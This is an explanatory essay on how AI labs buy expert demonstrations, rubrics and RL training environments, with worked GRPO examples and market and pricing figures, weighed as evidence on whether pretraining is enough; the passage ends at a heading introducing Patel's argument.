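# Purchased expert data and training environments as evidence on whether pretraining is enough

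## Expert data, training environments and the idea that pretraining is enough

Expert training data is material that AI developers buy from people with professional skills, such as physicians, lawyers, bankers and software engineers, to train large language models. Some of it is worked examples for a model to imitate. The rest is mostly scoring guides for judging a model's answers, and simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a score. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of general text.

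Purchases of expert data and training environments bear on a disagreement about whether pretraining is enough. One view is that the general text used in pretraining already contains nearly everything a model needs for professional work, and later training only has to bring the ability out. Another is that competence in a field such as medicine comes from handling real cases and seeing what happens. Purchased expertise lies somewhere between the two, since it comes from people who have handled real cases, but the model learns from it without handling any itself. How much it can do depends on how it changes the model, which varies with the kind of purchase.

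### Stages of training

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers pass a very large general corpus through the model and keep adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. They track progress with the pretraining loss, the average of $-\log p$ over text not used in training, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. The model that results from this stage is called a base model.

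A base model continues text rather than answering questions, even when it has the relevant fact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, the training stages after pretraining, illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush, then continues like a cluttered web page, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, gives the same name, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

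Many developers next add a stage called mid-training. The term has no agreed definition, as *OctoThinker* (2025) acknowledges before proposing one. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Developers select the data more narrowly than in pretraining, typically choosing code, mathematics and question-and-answer text, and mix in some general text. They use the stage to add languages or domains, extend the length of text a model can handle, make use of synthetic data, and prepare the model for post-training.

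Post-training covers everything after that. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers; preference tuning, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers; and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose results a program can verify. In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to favour those that scored well. Labs use purchased expertise mainly in supervised fine-tuning and RL, though they also reuse successful RL attempts as mid-training examples.

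### Demonstrations, rubrics and environments

A demonstration is a task together with a worked answer of the kind a good professional would give. One question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concerns a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. Reducing the formula's result to 150 takes clinical judgement, and a model that trains on the answer learns to reproduce both the calculation and the reduction. Gunjal and colleagues took their questions from existing collections and treated the reference answers as a proxy for a physician's. Where the work consists of actions,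 as in software, the demonstration is a record of the actions that solved the task.

A rubric lists weighted criteria for scoring an answer without prescribing its wording. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria. For each criterion, the expert first chooses a severity level, from "critically important" down to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight from -10 to +10, excluding zero. One negative criterion penalizes an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. Every criterion must test a single point, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to check it, so another language model can do the grading.

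PRBench is a test, but rubrics like the ones it uses can also be used for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a model with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations that OpenAI built as a test. OpenAI describes using such rubrics only for evaluation. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and that researchers use rubrics based on their feedback to judge accuracy, safety and completeness. Experts can also write a worked answer and a rubric as part of the same job. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, three lawyers in succession worked on the reference answer and criteria for each case.

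RL environments go further by giving the model something to act on. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, drew on accounts from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. They define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt with an objective and a grader that decides whether the model met it. In a typical software case, the environment contains an operating system, the usual tools and a code repository frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests to check that they pass. For finance, builders make imitation Bloomberg terminals and spreadsheets, and one spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks. Some people in the industry use "environment" for what others would call a single task.

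In the software case, the expert contributes through the choice of bug and, above all, through the tests, which define in advance what counts as a repair. This contribution is easy to overlook because no expert is involved once training begins.

### From a physician's rubric to a change in the weights

Suppose a physician writes a task in which a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The physician awards 10 points to an answer that warns of bleeding and advises against the combination, and 5 points to one that suggests taking acetaminophen instead after checking with the prescriber. An answer that tells the patient to stop taking warfarin loses 8 points.

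The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, but this example uses four. A grader model checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points. A common rule, which *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses for hospital cases, divides the sum by the total of the positive points, here 15, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

| Answer | Content | Points | Reward | Advantage |
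|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bleeding warning and acetaminophen | 15 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | Bleeding warning only | 10 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | Acetaminophen only | 5 | 0.33 | -0.45 |
| D | Acetaminophen, and advice to stop warfarin | -3, counted as 0 | 0.00 | -1.34 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, the advantage of answer $j$ in a group of $M$ answers is

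$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $R_j$ is the reward. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so answer A gets 0.5 / 0.37, or about +1.34.

The algorithm then attaches each answer's advantage to every token in it. At the start of an update, the direction in which the weights move is

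$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}A_j\,\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_{j,t})$$

Here $\pi(y_{j,t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of answer $j$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $|y_j|$ is the length of the answer. $\nabla$ is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The update makes tokens in A and B more probable and tokens in C and D less probable, and it pushes about three times as hard on A and D as on B and C. Dividing by length stops a long answer from counting more than a short one. GRPO also limits each step by comparing a token's new probability with its old one and removing the incentive to go beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20 percent, if a token in answer A began at a probability of 0.30, there is no incentive to raise it above 0.36.

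This procedure doesn't identify which sentence earned the points. The acetaminophen advice appears in A, C and D, whose advantages add up to -0.45, so training on this group of four slightly discourages a recommendation that the physician wanted to reward. The bleeding warning appears in A and B, whose advantages add up to +1.79. The mistake tends to average out over many samples, because an answer with the acetaminophen advice will on average outscore an otherwise equal one without it. That is one reason to draw 16 answers instead of four.

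The advantages are also relative to the other answers. If three answers earned 0.50 and a fourth earned 0.51, the fourth would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the others had earned 0 and it had earned 1. The best of several poor answers is therefore reinforced as strongly as the best of several good ones. The scoring rule also turns negative scores into zero, so an answer that scored -3 for dangerous advice gets the same score as one that said nothing useful. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this cut-off in part of their analysis by scaling between the lowest and highest possible scores. On that scale, the dangerous answer would get 0.22 and the useless one 0.35.

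A demonstration takes a much shorter path. The physician writes the ideal answer $y^*$ to the prompt $x$, and fine-tuning minimizes

$$L=-\sum_t\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

As Lambert points out, this is the pretraining loss, except that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Training makes every token of the physician's answer more probable, as if each had a fixed positive advantage, and no answer serves as a bad example. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6, so the training signal is strongest where the physician wrote something the model did not expect.

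Imitation trains the model on the physician's own words, including content the model might never have produced. In RL, the model trains on its own answers, and the physician's knowledge reaches it as a single score for each answer. RL can still work better. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a small model scored 20.4 percent on held-out HealthBench cases after imitating expert answers and 34.8 percent after RL on human-written rubrics.

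### Why a model must sometimes succeed

If all four answers in the example had earned the same reward, each reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the weights would not change. The model therefore learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open RL system that discards any prompt on which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

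This condition becomes a requirement for the people who build tasks. Several of those who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of getting any success depends on both the pass rate and the number of attempts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is 28 percent with 16 attempts, 73 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 128. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, it is only 12 percent even with 128 attempts.

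*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the cost of waiting for a mixed group. If $p$ is the pass rate, the expected number of attempts before the group contains both a success and a failure is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

That comes to 3 attempts when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.02, and 1,000 when it is 0.001. The floor of 2 or 3 percent therefore reflects the cost of sampling, and a developer who pays for more attempts can go below it unless the pass rate is exactly zero. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) does this by giving hard prompts a larger share of the sampling budget, to keep training from drifting towards problems of medium difficulty.

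Rubrics loosen the condition somewhat. The algorithm needs unequal rewards, and partial credit can supply them even if no answer is fully right. Without A, the model would still have learned something from B, C and D. But at least one answer must meet some criterion that another misses.

A task's difficulty also depends on the model and changes during training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a useful mix as some tasks with a pass rate of 0 percent, some at 5 percent and some at 30 percent. Practice on the easier tasks makes the impossible ones possible, and once a task's pass rate reaches about 70 percent, it may be time to drop it. Tasks at 0 percent may be unsolvable for anyone, so builders like to have a second person solve them blind. Purchased tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and a task that suits one lab's model may be useless for another's.

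RL therefore depends on ability that earlier training supplied. Where that ability is missing, a lab can first buy demonstrations and train the model to imitate them, raising the pass rate above zero. Fine-tuning needs only one good record of a solution, while RL needs many attempts of varying quality and a grader that can tell them apart. Barber and Denain heard that labs use fine-tuning when good solutions are easy to get but reliable grading or enough variation is hard to get. Labs that trail the leaders also use fine-tuning more, because large-scale RL is hard to run.

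### Three forms of pretraining sufficiency

Pretraining sufficiency is the claim that broad pretraining gives a model what a domain requires. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The strong form of the idea is that a base model's weights already contain whatever a tax lawyer or a radiologist has to know, and that a careful prompt is enough to put it to use. Taken literally, this fails on very simple cases. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may carry on with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the internet. A fairer version allows enough general post-training to make the model follow instructions and excludes only training in the domain itself. This version could be tested by training one copy of a model on material from the domain and giving another copy the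 best instructions anyone can write, along with the manuals and examples that a new employee would receive. It would count against the idea if the trained copy did much better and the gap lasted. The instructions would have to be written carefully, because a lazy prompt would produce the same gap.

The middle form accepts that post-training is necessary but holds that it only brings out what pretraining supplied, which researchers call elicitation. Lambert compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a chassis and engine and makes the car much faster over the year without replacing them. *LIMA* proposed a related idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that a small set of examples should be enough to teach the model a format. Lambert thinks *LIMA* was right that a few thousand examples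 can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but that it drew the wrong conclusion from this. RL on mathematics problems has taught base models to write out long chains of reasoning and raised their scores on other reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. RL has also grown in scale. The RL stage of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model from China, took about 5 percent as many processor hours as the pretraining of its base model, and later projects have devoted much more computing to RL. Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light post-training.

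A gain after post-training does not show whether pretraining is enough, because post-training could be eliciting skills the base model already had or adding new ones. When the Allen Institute for AI revised little more than the post-training of its small OLMoE model, the average score on a group of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, and either explanation fits. Stronger evidence of a new skill would be a kind of task that the base model never solves in a very large number of attempts but solves reliably, on fresh examples, after post-training. Even repeated failure can't prove that the base model never succeeds, since zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

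Under the pass-rate condition, RL can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, but improvements on single steps can compound into a large gain on a whole task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training on the separate steps raises each to 95 percent, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. One person could call that a new ability and another could say the model already had it in pieces, so the condition doesn't settle the question in favour of the middle form. A fair test has to fix in advance how many failed attempts show that a model "cannot" do a task. The condition does not apply to demonstrations, because an expert can write down a method that the model would not have found in any number of attempts.

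The weak form is only the claim that pretraining lets a model learn the remaining domains from little additional data. A model with a broad education might need a few thousand expert examples of some procedure where an untrained one would need millions. Large purchases of expert data are consistent with this claim, since small amounts per skill add up over many skills. The weak form would be hard to defend if developers trained a series of ever better base models on the same expert material and the amount needed to reach a given standard did not fall. It would also be hard to defend if every specialty, firm and piece of software needed its own full set of examples, even after the model had learned many others.

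The strong form roughly implies the other two. The middle form does not imply the weak one, because bringing out a latent ability can take a lot of data and computing.

### Learning by doing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI with electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread. They separate progress in methods, such as better language models, from progress in applications that people can rely on. In some fields, better methods quickly lead to reliable applications. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game does no harm.

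Driving has a similar loop. Better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, which yield better data, which in turn improve the software. Yet that loop took more than two decades because crashes do real harm, so each round could be only slightly riskier than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever errors are costly and simulation is difficult. They add that much of what organizations know is tacit and unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. The loop must then run separately in each sector, and for complex work perhaps in each organization, with privacy rules limiting what one can share with another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan writes, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing."

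The essay uses a hospital tool as an example of what a loop of this kind can reveal. The software company Epic built a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do once they suspect sepsis, so the system had been relying on the physician's diagnosis. The flaw was in the data from the beginning, but the internal tests could not expose it because they contained it too.

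Part of this argument concerns limits that no training data can remove. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that many of the limits on AI are external to the systems. Laws, habits and the structure of firms change slowly however good the models become, and the two expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Better rubrics would not change a licensing rule, for example. The rest of the argument is about what a system has to know to do the work well and where it can learn it. This part can be tested, and it would be weakened if a system trained only on bought and simulated material did as well on its first real cases as one that had been through several rounds of use.

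There is a reasonable case that bought data could achieve this. A physician whose rubric deducts 8 points for "stop taking warfarin" is passing on a lesson the profession learned from real patients, so the rubric contains second-hand experience. Training environments add a place where a model can fail thousands of times without harming anyone, which is also what makes chess easy. Some of the material is also close to practice, since the responses that physicians review for OpenAI reflect how patients and clinicians use ChatGPT.

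The warfarin example also shows a possible gap, because the grader rewards a warning for being in the answer, whether or not patients understand it. If the word "bleeding" frightened some patients into stopping their warfarin, no score would fall, and only a follow-up with patients would reveal the problem. Experts may also be poor at foreseeing errors that models often make but people rarely do. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar problem with rubrics written by a model. Penalties for likely mistakes made almost no difference to training, perhaps because writing a good penalty requires knowing how the model being trained tends to fail. Whether bought data can replace work in the field depends on how much of what practitioners have learned from outcomes they can put into an answer, a rubric or a simulation, and on how much the work relies on what they leave out.

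## What labs have bought since 2024, and at what price

Before 2024, most of the human work that AI labs bought needed little specialist training. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, outlined the market's history in a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. From about 2020, vendors recruited contractors in bulk to write example answers or pick the better of two responses. Heading into 2024, labs began asking for software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers instead. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the vendor Invisible Technologies, describes the same change in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*. He says the trade began with workers labelling pictures as cats or dogs, and Invisible now recruits far more people with master's degrees and doctorates.

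The change came partly because chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No similar check existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics.

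The feature describes a content marketer it calls Katya, who lost work to AI and joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. They paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it.

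In October 2025, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that OpenAI also had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project code-named Mercury, including some from JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI paid them $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for transactions such as restructurings and stock market listings. Bankers use these models, which are spreadsheets, to value companies and plan deals. If 100 people had worked full time for a year at that rate, the cost would have been about $30 million.

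Mercor's job listing *Investment Banking Expert* asks for at least five years' experience. The work includes writing tasks, producing model pitch books and valuations, and writing rubrics that separate real banking judgement from "generic textbook or interview-prep-level recall". A model could be expected to have learned textbook knowledge in pretraining, so Mercor was asking for expertise beyond that.

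Pay depends on the profession and on how hard the person is to find. In late 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East, Mercor was offering $60 to $80 an hour for recreation workers, $90 to $120 for legal experts and $160 to $185 for general practitioners in Ireland. Surge AI, a rival, said it paid some experts as much as $500 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is a top rate for one kind of attorney, so comparing it with Mercor's general listing doesn't show how much lawyers' pay rose.

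Labs still buy the older kind of work. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, says models need steady training even on basic problems. Katya's next job from Mercor was rating chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English.

### From copied websites to simulated firms

A rubric for a written answer does little to teach a model to operate software, so labs also began buying RL environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the early versions as copies of websites. Vendors hire overseas developers to reproduce a site such as DoorDash, then sell the copy to a lab for about $20,000. OpenAI bought hundreds of these to develop ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can use websites. At that price, 300 copies would have cost $6 million, and a lab can reuse them for later models.

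Other vendors copied office software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. A lab can combine several copies so that, while a model is building a feature in a code editor, it receives a Slack message asking for a change to that feature. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees, and none of those served more than about three customers.

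Mercor bought one of them, Deeptune, in July 2026 on terms that were not public (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, and Mercor was already a customer. Deeptune's chief executive compares the product to a flight simulator. Foody said at the time that environments had become the main constraint on training. That may be right, but Foody had an interest in saying so because he had personally invested in Deeptune less than four months earlier with the purchase in mind.

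The most ambitious environments imitate a firm's work as well as its software. Foody divides an environment into apps, tasks and a "world", meaning the messages, slides, documents and spreadsheets that a real project would accumulate. For a legal world, Mercor had lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a project they had worked on, then outline all the emails and files it would have produced, down to the file sizes. AI models helped to write the contents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. In one task, the model must use this material to work out the maximum liability of an oil tanker company, and a rubric scores its answer. The lawyers therefore supplied the irrelevant material that a lawyer has to sort through, as well as the standard for a correct answer.

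These worlds mostly lack simulated colleagues. Most people Foody asks say that 60 or 70 percent of their work involves dealing with others, but Foody roughly estimates that only 1 percent of AI tests measure this. Mercor expects to add simulated co-workers and tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Foody says today's agents mostly aren't trained on tasks that take them more than ten hours.

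### How the labs buy

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether it did so is not public. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think Anthropic wants many suppliers so that competition will lower prices. They believe OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams have driven the purchases. Google also owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail, so it has less need to pay for copies of them.

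Labs do some of this work themselves. OpenAI is building its own human data team and has a private platform, Feather, for its contractors. xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it was founded. Barber and Denain heard that labs do this to avoid paying a vendor's margin and to keep their training priorities secret. In areas such as AI research, labs already have the experts. Fitzpatrick, who has an obvious interest in the matter, thinks most labs will struggle to do the work themselves, because a client may want 50 computational biologists overnight and usable data within a week.

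Labs also get some tasks without paying an expert to write them. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and record the bugs they fix. Kourabi and Patel describe how developers can automate this extraction and use the original programmers' tests to grade solutions. Few professions leave such a public record, which helps explain why labs pay for tasks in law and finance. Labs have also started to buy companies' private work records.

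### What the vendors earn

Scale AI was one of the largest vendors in 2024. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Scale's revenue that year at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. In 2025 Meta announced a $14.3 billion investment in Scale and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and other labs then largely stopped buying from Scale because they did not want a competitor to see which data they valued most.

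Surge AI was well placed to take over the work. It had charged two to five times Scale's rates and, according to TBPN Digest, had brought in more than $1 billion in 2024 with 110 employees. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, gave a similar revenue figure and said Surge was profitable and had taken no outside investment. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Turing, which supplies both experts and environments, told SiliconANGLE (2025) in March 2025 that its annualized revenue had tripled in a year to $300 million.

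Handshake has grown even faster. It began as a job site for college graduates and moved into AI training in early 2025. The Information reported that annualized revenue from that business was nearly $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier.

Mercor's finances are the best documented, because The Information obtained documents about them in July 2026. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. AI model makers supplied about 91 percent of that $614 million, or roughly $560 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

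These are gross figures, meaning everything customers paid before Mercor paid its contractors, so they are the right ones for estimating what labs spend on expertise. About two thirds of the money goes to the contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's gross margin, the share left after direct costs, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

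*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026. That would come to about $1.5 billion over a year. If contractor pay is two thirds of revenue, Mercor's customers were paying about $2.2 billion a year, which roughly fits the $2 billion annualized rate that Mercor reported for June. The daily total is about $133 per contractor, or about an hour and a half of work at the average of just over $85 an hour that Mercor gave in late 2025, so most of the contractors are probably working part-time or in short bursts.

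Handshake seems to pay out a similar share of its revenue. Handshake (2026) said in a June 2026 job advertisement that it pays more than 30,000 people about $60 million a month, or 72 percent of annualized revenue of $1 billion. Asplund's estimate in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* implies about 68 percent of Handshake's AI revenue.

| Vendor | Gross revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
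| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | The Information |
| Handshake, AI training only | Nearly $1 billion, annualized | April 2026 | The Information |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Moreau |
| Turing | $300 million, annualized | March 2025 | SiliconANGLE |
| Scale AI | $870 million, or over $1.4 billion | 2024 | TBPN Digest; Kourabi and Patel |

Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025 in its profile *Mercor*, about twice the company's actual revenue for that year. Annualized revenue scales up a recent month or so to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers have actually paid. Sacra's estimate for the end of October 2026 is $3 billion. Mercor had told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

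In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, names Nvidia and Salesforce among the investors. The round included a sale of employees' shares, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, points out that the company has not said how much of the money was new capital.

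Mercor's growth depends on a few customers who could leave. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after hackers breached the company's systems in spring 2026, and had not resumed it by July. Mercor forecasts that model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses. It is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

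### The price of a task

Labs often pay by the task, usually $200 to $2,000, according to several people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026. A very complex software engineering task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. Contracts often came to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive access to an environment or task, which keeps rivals from training on it, cost four to five times as much, so a vendor that could find more than five buyers would earn more by selling without exclusivity.

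Foody gave a wider range in mid-2026, from $50 to $10,000. Some of these tasks would take a person a few hours and others up to a month. A task that takes an expert ten hours to create at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500. At a gross margin of 33 percent, it would sell for about $2,240, close to the $2,000 Foody used as an example. Mercor bases its prices partly on cost and partly on how much a customer would pay to reach the top of a particular ranking.

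Foody also said some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that would be $100 million a month from one customer, almost as much as the $102 million a month Mercor averaged from all its customers in the first half of 2026. So most tasks in orders of that size must have cost much less than $2,000, unless such orders were rare or began only around the middle of the year.

A vendor called Mechanize has argued that labs should pay more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compare the price of a task with the cost of the computing that a lab uses to train on it. They assume that each attempt at a task produces 500,000 tokens and that the model makes 64 attempts. They value the computing at $15 per million tokens, which was the price xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. The cost in dollars of using one task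 in one training run is then

$$500{,}000\times\frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 64=480$$

If a lab uses the task in five runs, including experiments, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues conclude that paying only $100 for a task makes little sense when a bad one would waste so much computing. They expected labs to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In August 2025, when they wrote, attempts at the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens. The 500,000 figure assumes another year of fivefold growth. At 100,000 tokens, a task would have cost $96 per run and $480 over five runs, so they put the sensible minimum at the time at around $500. Using 16 attempts instead of 64 cuts the cost by three quarters. The $15 price is what a customer pays, and it represents a lab's real cost only if the lab could otherwise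 have sold the same computing at that price.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that a lab should spend as much on a task as on the computing. A cheap task with a reliable grader wastes nothing, so the argument works only if paying more gets better tasks. There is some evidence that it does. Barber and Denain heard that builders need many rounds of checking before a grader is hard to cheat, and that the biggest obstacle to growth is keeping quality up while producing more tasks. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. By mid-2026, prices of around $2,000 were common enough for Foody to use one as an example. That is near the bottom of the range Mechanize predicted, but Mercor was also still selling tasks for $50.

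### Spending on data and on computing

A lab that paid $2,000 for a task and $2,400 for the computing would spend similar amounts on each. Across a lab's whole budget, though, data costs much less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is about 5 percent of that $19 billion. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but even allowing for this, Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to remain far larger than spending on environments.

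The two comparisons are compatible because a lab uses computing for much more than training on purchased tasks. If a lab spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would have 500,000 tasks. By Mechanize's estimate, using each one in five runs would cost $1.2 billion in computing, or about 6 percent of $19 billion. The rest could go to pretraining, experiments and training on tasks the lab made or collected itself.

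Labs do not publish their total spending on data, and vendors' revenues give only a rough idea of it. Sacra's $3 billion revenue figure for Mercor and the figures above for Handshake, Surge and Turing add up to a little under $6 billion a year, less than a third of OpenAI's projected computing bill. These figures date from between March 2025 and October 2026 and include revenue from some customers that are not AI labs. The total leaves out Scale, dozens of smaller vendors and everything the labs do in-house.

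### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these figures come from leaks or from companies with something to sell. Mercor's numbers became public while it was raising money, and its chief executive was speaking to potential customers. Dina (2026) warned in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the company's headline revenue was gross. The report about Anthropic concerned a discussion, and no public source shows what the company later spent.

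It is also hard to know how much expertise the money bought. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents showing that OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Contractors described colleagues losing their jobs for having AI do the work, and one person who had trained models for several companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. Yet Foody said in the Sequoia talk that experts building simulated data rooms should definitely use language models, because doing so makes the experts more efficient. Mercor may have different rules for different work, but models could have written a good deal of the text produced in the hours it records as expert time.

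Finally, outsiders rarely know what a lab did with a purchase. Some purchases are only for testing models, and spending on testing is weak evidence of what a model lacks after pretraining. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. If that holds generally, most spending on environments is for training, but this is one person's impression of one part of the market. Even sellers often don't know what kind of training their products are used for. One founder could not say how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much to produce demonstrations.

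## What can be inferred from the spending

The scale of labs' purchases might be informative even when outsiders can't see how labs use them. A lab has little reason to pay bankers to teach a model financial spreadsheets if it expects the model to learn them on the job within a year or two. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* to argue that human-level AI was not close. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, is not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi about RL environments. He changed his forecast in November 2026 but kept much of his view of what models lack.

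### Patel's argument, step by step

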